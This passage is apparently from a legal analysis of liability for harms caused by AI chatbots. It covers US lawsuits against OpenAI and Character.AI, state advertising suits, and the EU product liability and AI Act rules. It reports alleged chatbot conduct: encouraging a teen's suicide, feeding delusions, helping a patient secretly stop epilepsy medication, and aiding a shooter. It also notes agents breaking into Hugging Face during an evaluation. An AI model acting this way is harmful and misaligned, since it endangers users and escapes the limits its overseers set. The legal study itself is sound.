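OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that ChatGPT often responded as a sensible person would. The parents can cite them as evidence that it repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation carried on, much as Tesla's software locked George McGee out of Autopilot 23 times and let him back in. The jury would need to see what ChatGPT wrote before and after each referral. OpenAI argues that the parents quoted selectively and has given the court the full transcripts, but they are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

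The terms are unlikely to decide the case, because contract clauses generally don't bar product liability claims for personal injury, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with 11 other cases for joint handling, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). He also paused the cases, including any challenge to the legal basis of the claims, until a judge took over the joint proceeding. By late July that judge was still planning the next steps. There were by then about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot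 harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). There appears to be no ruling yet on the misuse defence.

The newer cases will test other parts of OpenAI's answer. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings such lawsuits, announced one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who allegedly had no history of mental health problems. His family claims that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI can't point to an earlier illness as it does in *Raine*, and it will be harder to argue that he misused ChatGPT, because ChatGPT raised the subject.

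### Product, speech and Section 230

A developer can raise three objections that could end or narrow the case before a jury hears about misuse. The main ruling on them so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy.

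| The developer's objection | What it gains if it wins | What Conway did |
|---|---|---|
| **A chatbot is a service, not a product** | Strict liability claims fail, but negligence claims may survive | Allowed product claims about defects in the app |
| **The output is protected speech** | The Constitution limits liability for what the chatbot says | Declined to treat the output as speech at that stage |
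| **Section 230 applies** | Immunity from claims over content that someone else provided | Did not address it |

Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* quotes Conway as treating Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore bring product claims over the app's failure to check users' ages or let them filter out indecent content, but not over the conversations themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reads the decision more broadly, as treating the language model as a product and opening the way to strict liability for AI systems. The narrower reading fits Conway's words better.

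Her distinction resembles an older one about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had relied on an encyclopedia to identify. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas and expression in a book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass.

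A chat assistant resembles the encyclopedia when it explains how fever medicine works, but it is closer to the chart when it takes a child's weight and gives a dose, because it then turns facts about one situation into an instruction that someone will follow. It can also ask a parent how much the child weighs, whereas an encyclopedia's publisher can't question its readers. These differences are good reasons not to extend *Winter* to every chatbot answer, although plaintiffs can find little support in *Garcia* for claims about content.

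Lawyers can avoid part of this problem by describing the defect as part of the product's design. The Raines, for example, blame ChatGPT's memory and agreeable manner as well as particular messages. Rulings about social media support that approach. In a case against Meta and YouTube discussed by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, the trial court distinguished liability for content from liability for product design when it considered both Section 230 and free speech. But a social network's design is easier to separate from its content because users write most of the posts, while ChatGPT's tendency to flatter people exists mainly in the sentences it produces.

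Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* stresses that she limited this refusal to that stage of the case. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

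AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, called her refusal unfortunate. Critics in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protected as speech in 2011, and warned that without protection a government could dictate which political views a chatbot may express. The Free Speech Center worries that developers facing broad liability would cut back some of the most useful information. That could include help with the tenant's eviction notice.

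The worry about political control is serious, but courts can protect opinions in a chatbot's output without protecting every instruction. American law already holds people liable for some kinds of speech, including fraud and defamation. A court could protect a chatbot's output when it expresses opinions about marriage and still allow a claim over an instruction to take the wrong dose.

Section 230, a 1996 law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum when a user posts a dangerous remedy, but a chatbot writes its own answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, has said that Section 230 "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content, according to the magazine Reason. Developers could argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. The law professor Eugene Volokh has a good reply in the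 Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. He points out that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before.

This objection looks like the weakest of the three, but courts have had few chances to test it on chatbots. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have already rejected it for chatbots, which goes further than *Garcia* does. Developers also have a reason not to press the objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that a company that can win on other grounds would be foolish to risk a ruling that removes the protection altogether.

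A federal court may rule on these questions before the California state judge does. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the decision concerned only the overlap with related state cases. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

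### How disclaimers helped in *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia state court decided for OpenAI without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact. It also found that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors showed the company had not been negligent.

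The *Walters* decision is less useful to a developer whose user has been physically harmed. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, and a disclaimer can change that. The journalist in *Walters* soon found that the story was false and never published it. In a product liability case, somebody has usually believed the answer and acted on it, and the court asks whether a safer design would have prevented the injury. Most people in the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed a model's advice despite a general caution, so a court would find it hard to conclude that only unreasonable people do so.

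The court's second reason applies more easily to other claims. Evidence that OpenAI worked hard to reduce errors would also help the company against a negligence claim over medical advice. That evidence would help less under strict liability, which depends on the product rather than the effort behind it.

### Patients who followed ChatGPT's advice

Two lawsuits from 2026 concern people who asked chatbots about their own health. In one, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

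The other case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who worked on machine learning at Amazon in Seattle and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the dose went from 400 milligrams to zero. The parents also allege that ChatGPT helped her hide the reduction from her doctors (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026). No court has tested these claims.

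Misuse is harder to argue here than in *Raine*. Neither patient allegedly hid anything from ChatGPT, and questions about symptoms and medicines are among the most predictable that people ask. OpenAI's October 2025 rule on the "provision" of tailored medical advice was in force when Wan died, but it hardly applies to a patient who only received the advice.

OpenAI could make more of Wan's profession by arguing that a machine-learning engineer is a sophisticated user who needs no warning that language models make mistakes. Wan presumably knew that ChatGPT could be wrong in general, but recognising an unsafe schedule for reducing an anti-seizure drug takes medical training. Her alleged secrecy is a better point for OpenAI, because her doctors could have stopped the reduction had they known about it. That point would be much weaker if the transcripts show ChatGPT helping her to keep the secret.

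Causation will be difficult to prove in both cases. The medical examiner recorded Wan's death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication. Her parents will need experts to show that stopping the drug contributed to her death. The pastor must show that he would have sought care earlier without ChatGPT's advice, and that earlier care would have prevented the embolism or made it less serious.

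The pastor faces another obstacle under *Garcia*, because his complaint is about what ChatGPT told him, which is close to the "ideas or expressions" that Conway excluded from the product claims. People who relied on ordinary advice may therefore have the best answer to the misuse defence, but they may also have the most difficulty showing that they have a product claim at all. They could allege a design defect, such as a failure to ask about urgent symptoms before reassuring someone, or claim negligence.

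Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents also accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepted this, it might compare the schedule with what a competent doctor would have prescribed, and OpenAI could no longer defend itself just by saying that people know chatbots make mistakes.

### A user with a criminal plan

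A developer's argument that it could not foresee the harm is most persuasive when the user is planning a crime. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised the gunman on how to carry out the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Associated Press). Her claims include negligence, and she argues that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a substantial factor in the harm.

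OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Courts are usually reluctant to hold a company liable for a crime that someone else chose to commit. Many people ask about guns or the busy times on a campus for innocent reasons, and a developer that reported all of them to the police would intrude on many users to find very few criminals. Wang and colleagues' comparison with the inventor of the telephone is somewhat persuasive here.

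But whether OpenAI should have warned someone is a separate question from whether ChatGPT should have answered. A developer can foresee that some users will ask for help with violence without predicting a particular attack. OpenAI has a good defence if the questions looked harmless even when read together. If together they pointed to an attack, the widow can argue that a reasonably designed chatbot would have detected the pattern and stopped answering. She is also in a better position on fault than a user would be, because her husband wasn't using ChatGPT and so can't have misused it.

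Once a developer has received a complaint that a user is dangerous, it can no longer say that it had no way of knowing about the danger from that person. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered it to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

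### Claims about the advertising

State governments have instead sued over what OpenAI says about ChatGPT. Consumer protection law bars companies from misleading customers, and a state can enforce it without proving that a chatbot is a product. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own statements, and the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising. The misuse defence is also largely irrelevant, because a false advertisement misleads people before they use the chatbot.

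On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe and reliable for nearly any task without disclosing in its advertisements that ChatGPT can be wrong. Its examples include advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnoses mechanical problems and creates self-care plans, and social media posts about managing one's healthcare. It also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida wants a court to stop these practices and to hold Altman personally liable.

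To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida relies partly on a study by broadcasters in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about news. That is weak evidence about the tasks in the advertisements, such as farm records or car repairs. Florida would have a stronger case if it tested ChatGPT on those tasks.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, and falsely called ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice, and some add claims about children's data. Product liability law would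 usually not cover losses from the tax advice.

These are allegations too, and nine state courts could come to different conclusions. OpenAI can point to the notices in ChatGPT that it makes mistakes, and *Walters* gives that defence some support. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that no reasonable person takes ChatGPT's answers as fact while advertising it for decisions that depend on facts. OpenAI can also argue that phrases such as Altman's are the ordinary exaggeration customers expect from a seller. That argument works better for "experts in your pocket" than for an advertisement showing ChatGPT diagnosing a fault.

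Consumer protection cases typically lead to penalties, refunds or changes in advertising, so even if the states win, the people whose injuries they describe would still need to bring separate claims for compensation.

In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalized its order against DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company. The order required DoNotPay to tell past subscribers about the limits of its legal services and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a human lawyer. Because the company settled, no court ruled on whether its advertising was deceptive. Under a similar order, the developer of a general-purpose assistant would need evidence for each professional task it advertised, so it might have to test the assistant on those tasks or drop the claims.

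## Foreseeable use in the EU's new product liability law

European legislators have largely settled whether a chatbot is a product, a question American courts are still deciding. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable when a defect injures someone, even if they were careful. The directive, which replaces one from 1985, requires courts to consider foreseeable use and stops manufacturers from using contract terms against an injured person.

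### Where and when the law applies

The new rules cover products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany has since published its law, on 27 October, and that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the directive's deadline, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*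 (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament.

Until a state writes the directive into national law, a person injured there generally can't rely on it against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A parent in Vienna may therefore have a weaker claim than one in Munich over the same answer from the same assistant. Once the national laws are in place, they should differ little, because Article 3 bars states from being stricter or more lenient than the directive except where it allows them to be.

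Assistants already on the market raise a separate problem. A product counts as placed on the market when someone first supplies it, which for ChatGPT was in 2022. But under recital 40, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied, even if the modification is a software update. Putting a new model behind an old assistant could qualify if it increases the danger and changes what the assistant does in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A developer could reply that it always planned to upgrade the model.

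### Software, services and information

Recital 13 covers software whether people download it or use it over the internet, and it names providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The law also covers free products if they are supplied commercially. Under recital 14, software supplied in exchange for personal data usually meets that condition.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, such as a small model that a student uploads for anyone to use. If a start-up builds a commercial product on that model, the start-up, not the student, is liable for the model's defects. Meta would find it harder to claim this exemption for Llama, because Recital 14 describes free software as software that anyone may run, change and share, and Meta's licence forbids some uses.

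The directive does not cover services as such, which are hard to distinguish from software that runs on the developer's own computers. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), from the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit body, tentatively proposes a test based on who uses the software. By analogy, someone who drives their own car is using a product, while a taxi company uses the car to provide a service to its passenger. For software, the test depends on who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts and who first checks the output.

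A parent who asks a chat assistant about fever medicine does all four, so the assistant is a product. The European Law Institute thinks a companion chatbot also clearly qualifies. When a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer, the system is a product in a claim against its developer, while the hospital's interpretation of the output is a service. The test would be harder to apply to an agent that picks its own tools and checks its own work overnight, because the user does little after the first instruction.

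If a court did class an assistant as a service, there might be two other ways to bring a claim. First, a developer that uses its own defective model to provide a service might be liable as the model's manufacturer. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a hospital operator had made and used in treating a patient. The European Law Institute concedes that the Court might not extend that ruling to software so closely tied to a service. Second, the service might count as part of the app through which people reach it, though the Institute concedes that this argument may be far-fetched.

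Information is not a product either, and in *Krone* (2021) the Court refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. To show how far this exclusion should go, the European Law Institute imagines a social network displaying a user's post that recommends leaving a horseradish poultice on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. The network is only passing on information, like the newspaper. But if its AI system writes the recipe from several sources, the system's own operation has caused the injury and the exclusion no longer applies. The exclusion also doesn't apply if a badly trained algorithm picks out the wrong recipe when many users have posted the right one.

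On this view, the directive covers a dose that an assistant calculates for a child. That is much better for injured users than *Garcia*, in which Judge Conway excluded ideas and expressions from the product claims. But it is still a scholarly proposal that no court has adopted. It is also unclear what should happen when an assistant searches the web and repeats a mistake from a hospital's page, since the assistant wrote the sentence but did not make the error.

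### The test for a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. Under Recital 30, the expected safety is what the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever a particular user expected. The argument that everyone knows AI makes things up is therefore weaker here than under the American consumer expectations test, because people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect.

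The court must consider all the circumstances, and what the developer states about its product is only one of them. Article 7 lists nine, including the product's presentation, which covers its labelling and instructions. Recital 30 adds its intended purpose. A parent who asks an assistant about medicine may expect less of it if the developer consistently presents it as a programming tool, and more if the developer invites people to connect their medical records.

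Another factor is the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, the Commission's original proposal referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The article in the final directive mentions only use. Misuse appears in recital 31, which extends foreseeable use to "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recital's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so the change slightly weakened the position of people who misuse a product, and those who misuse it unreasonably may get no help.

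Recital 46, which explains a rule about proof, narrows the idea further by limiting foreseeable behaviour to what is "lawful and readily predictable". The AI Act's recital on misuse uses almost the same phrase but omits "lawful". Under Recital 46, a fraudster's use of an assistant would therefore not count as foreseeable, however easily the developer could predict it. The parent's question and the lonely widower's evening conversations do count. Many uses that only a usage policy forbids most likely count too, because breaking a company's rules is not in itself unlawful or unreasonable. A distressed teenager who rewords a question to get past a safeguard is a harder case, because a developer could call that unreasonable even though young people predictably do it.

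Courts must also consider the specific needs of the group for whom the product is intended. The European Law Institute infers that software for children or other vulnerable people has to be safer than software for the average adult. Declaring that an assistant is for adults only would do little to avoid this higher standard if the developer knows that children use it, since their foreseeable behaviour counts anyway.

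The other circumstances include a product's ability to keep learning, its effect in combination with other products, and mandatory safety requirements, which a court might take to include duties under the AI Act. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is answerable for harm, and that description fits language models rather well. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls. A developer that can update its model at any time keeps that control, so it is liable for an update that makes a safe assistant dangerous. However, releasing a better model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

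Under recital 31, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". American law has moved in the same direction. Warnings still matter because they are part of the product's presentation, which helps determine whether it is defective. A specific warning about children's doses might change the outcome of a close case, but a line under the text box saying that the assistant can make mistakes probably wouldn't.

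It is unclear how many mistakes the public has to accept. The European Law Institute stresses that the law does not require absolute safety and that software errors are largely unavoidable. Unlike many American plaintiffs, an injured person probably doesn't have to show how the developer could have built a better model. But lawyers disagree about whether a European court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, or against the cost of making it safer, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided. An assistant that gets one medicine dose in ten thousand wrong may make fewer mistakes than a tired parent reading the leaflet, and a court that refused to weigh benefits would have to ignore this.

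### Which losses count

The directive protects only human beings, and only against certain kinds of damage.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| **A child is poisoned by a wrong dose** | Yes |
| **The widower develops an illness such as depression, and a doctor certifies it** | Yes |
| **The widower feels more isolated but has no medical condition** | No |
| **A coding agent deletes someone's family photographs** | Yes, unless they can restore them free of charge |
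| **The agent deletes a freelancer's work files** | No |
| **An investor loses €50,000 on bad advice** | No |
| **An applicant loses a job because an assistant ranked CVs unfairly** | No |

A person with a covered injury can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and missed wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. As Januschewsky notes, the new law also drops the €500 that people previously had to bear themselves when a product damaged their property.

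Recital 24 excludes pure financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination unless they accompany damage that the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear losses from its AI agent. The directive would not help those customers, because their only loss is money. It also offers no remedy for bad advice on much of what people ask about. Careers and personal finance together made up 37% of the conversations in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, and bad advice on either will usually leave people with less money or fewer opportunities, but uninjured.

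### Proving the claim

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Because the developer holds most of the evidence, Article 9 requires it to disclose what is relevant once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Under recital 42, a developer may have to compile documents that don't yet exist. A parent could ask for a summary of how often the assistant gave wrong doses in tests and what the developer's logs showed about such questions. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules. Developers can also request evidence, and one might ask for a record of what else the parent read that night.

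Article 10 then allows courts to presume some facts unless the developer disproves them. A court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. The European Law Institute points out that a court needs some idea of what a product should never do before it can call a malfunction obvious. If a model recommended ten times the maximum dose of a drug, that would probably count as an obvious malfunction. Wrongly reassuring someone with chest pain might not, since doctors sometimes do the same.

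A further presumption could matter more for AI. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under Recital 48, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make this presumption easier to obtain, and it is unclear whether the directive allows that.

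These presumptions are most useful when the doubt is technical. They are less useful when everyone agrees about what happened but someone made a decision between the model's answer and the injury, such as a parent measuring out a dose or a patient stopping their tablets. The European Law Institute explains that each country's law determines whether such a decision breaks the causal link, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

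It also cites a 2020 study's principle that people's foreseeable reactions to software, including their tendency to trust automated advice, are part of how the software operates. Courts would do well to adopt this principle. Most people in the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed a model's advice, so it makes little sense to treat reliance as an unexpected break in causation.

Developers have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. This defence may help with a new kind of failure, but it is unlikely to help when a model invents facts, a problem researchers have documented for years. Member states may depart from the defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany is keeping it, except for genetically engineered products.

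### A European version of *Raine*

The European Law Institute expects lawsuits like *Raine v. OpenAI* to reach European courts and has considered a similar case, in which a companion chatbot strongly suggests suicide to a lonely user. The chatbot is a product, the directive covers injuries like the user's, and the developer's terms of service would not bar the claim. National judges would then have to decide whether the public is entitled to a chatbot that doesn't encourage suicide, and they would very likely decide that it is.

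Causation would be the main obstacle. The final act is the user's own, and other causes, such as bullying, may have contributed. The directive leaves both problems to national law. American plaintiffs also complain of anxiety and lost enjoyment of life. In Europe these would count only as part of a medically recognised condition or as a consequence of another covered injury. A European family would probably find it easier than the Raines to establish that there is a product, but would not necessarily be more likely to win. The directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages such as the $200 million awarded against Tesla.

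### Who pays, and how much

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a start-up builds a medication adviser on a developer's model, the model is very likely a component even though it runs on the developer's computers. The developer then gains little by calling its model a service, because the distinction between products and services hardly matters for components.

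The developer's liability depends on whether the defect comes from the model or from the rest of the start-up's product. If the model confuses milligrams with millilitres, the model is a defective component and the patient can claim against either company. If the start-up instructed the model never to ask about weight, the developer can argue under Article 11 that the defect came from the design of the start-up's product. The developer might make the same argument if the start-up ignored a rule requiring a professional to review the advice. That argument would not excuse the developer if the model itself was dangerous.

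When both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, which matters if the start-up has no money. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law and their contract. A small software firm that supplies a component may agree with the product's manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek a contribution from it. This protects small suppliers from large customers, but the supplier of a general-purpose AI model is usually the larger company.

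A company that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer itself. Januschewsky advises anyone who reworks an open-source project and sells the result to expect to be treated as a manufacturer. A company that retrains a model to give medical advice could also become one, although it would not be liable for a defect in a part that its changes did not affect. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as most large AI developers are, injured people can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

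Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, because the protection would mean little if companies could contract out of it (recital 56). As in America, a clause that caps damages at $100 therefore matters only for losses outside the product rules, such as the investor's €50,000, and even for those losses the clause could be unfair under other consumer law.

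The user's own carelessness can still reduce or eliminate the compensation. Article 13 covers only fault by the injured person or by someone for whom that person is responsible. Recital 55 gives the example of a person who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. An adult who ignored a clear and specific warning from an assistant might similarly lose part of a claim.

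The rule is more generous to victims when somebody else was careless, because a third party's conduct does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. A parent's failure to read the leaflet, for example, should not reduce a child's compensation, because the child is not responsible for the parent. The difference from American law can be large. The jury in *Benavides* put 67% of the blame on the driver, which left Tesla owing about $43 million of the victims' $129 million in losses. Under Article 13, Tesla would have owed them the whole $129 million, though it could have tried to recover some of it from the driver.

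### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The proposal concerned claims based on fault, such as negligence. The European Law Institute describes it as an attempt to harmonise at least the rules on evidence and the burden of proof. It would have made existing claims easier to prove, but would not have made new kinds of loss recoverable.

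The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters most to people the new product liability law doesn't cover. A rejected job applicant can still sue the recruiter under national discrimination law, and an investor may have a claim for negligence or breach of contract. A patient may also have a claim against a hospital that used a sound AI system carelessly. But these claims depend on the national laws of 27 member states, and the claimants can't use the disclosure rules and presumptions that help people with a product claim.

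The European Parliament debated the gap in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The AI Act may prevent some injuries, but it does not replace a right to compensation.

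Van Sparrentak's point about testing is a good one. Jahangir (2026) observes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have sharpened the debate over who is responsible for harm a system causes before its commercial release. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Under the new directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

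## What the EU AI Act asks of model providers

Chapter V of the AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Every provider must document its models, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. The chapter took effect on 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Those models include GPT-4o, which was used in the British advice trial.

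The Act's definitions of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse cover only AI systems. Chapter V refers to the tasks a model "is intended to perform" but doesn't define the phrase.

### What a provider must write down

The European Commission's current text of *Article 53* requires a provider to keep two sets of documents up to date, one for public authorities and one for firms that want to build the model into their own products. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

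Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the first set of documents. *AI Act Documents* shows that the list starts with the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of AI systems it can be built into and the usage policies that apply. *Annex XII* requires providers to give the same information to firms that build on the model, and to explain how the model works with other hardware and software.

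| | Public authorities | Firms building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended tasks and usage policy** | On request | Yes | No duty |
| **Results of the provider's tests** | On request | Only as needed to understand the model's limits | No duty |
| **Summary of training content** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pandit and colleagues found that none of six consumer contracts described what the service was suitable for. The Act requires such a description, but consumers have no right to see it.

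Neither annex requires developers to report what people actually do with the model. A developer whose logs show many questions about medicine doses can list writing, research and programming as the intended tasks, attach its usage policy, and appear to have complied fully. The duty to downstream firms is more demanding, because the documents must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer that knows its model sometimes confuses milligrams with millilitres can hardly meet that duty without telling a start-up that is building a medication adviser. The developer does not have to give the same explanation to a parent who uses its own chat assistant.

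Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model is in the most advanced group. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and "the information on model usage". The European Commission adds that the licence must allow use, modification and distribution, and that the provider must not charge for the model. Meta's Llama licence probably wouldn't qualify here either. The exemption is reasonable for a university that releases a small model. But Chae and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the model cards for popular open-weight models referred to a usage policy, so a start-up may learn little about a model's limits from the public documents that replace the private ones.

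### The Code of Practice

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. Under "intended uses", a provider may describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts or prohibits beyond what the law already bans. The recommended length is about 200 words. Separate entries cover the usage policy, or a statement that there isn't one, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into.

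Letting providers list restricted uses instead of intended ones is a weakness, because Annex XI requires them to say what the model is for, and a list of prohibitions doesn't do that. However, the form also instructs providers to base their answer on their terms, sales material and technical documents. A company that advertises help with medical records but leaves health out of its form would contradict its advertising.

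Firms that build on the model can see the provider's answers about its uses. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can see them on request, and national authorities must ask through the AI Office. Officials must keep the answers confidential, and the Code only encourages providers to publish them. An injured person therefore can't look up the form, but might obtain it in court under the disclosure rules of the new product liability directive.

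The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

Signing doesn't prove that a company complies. As the European Parliament explains, only an official European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

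### Models with systemic risk

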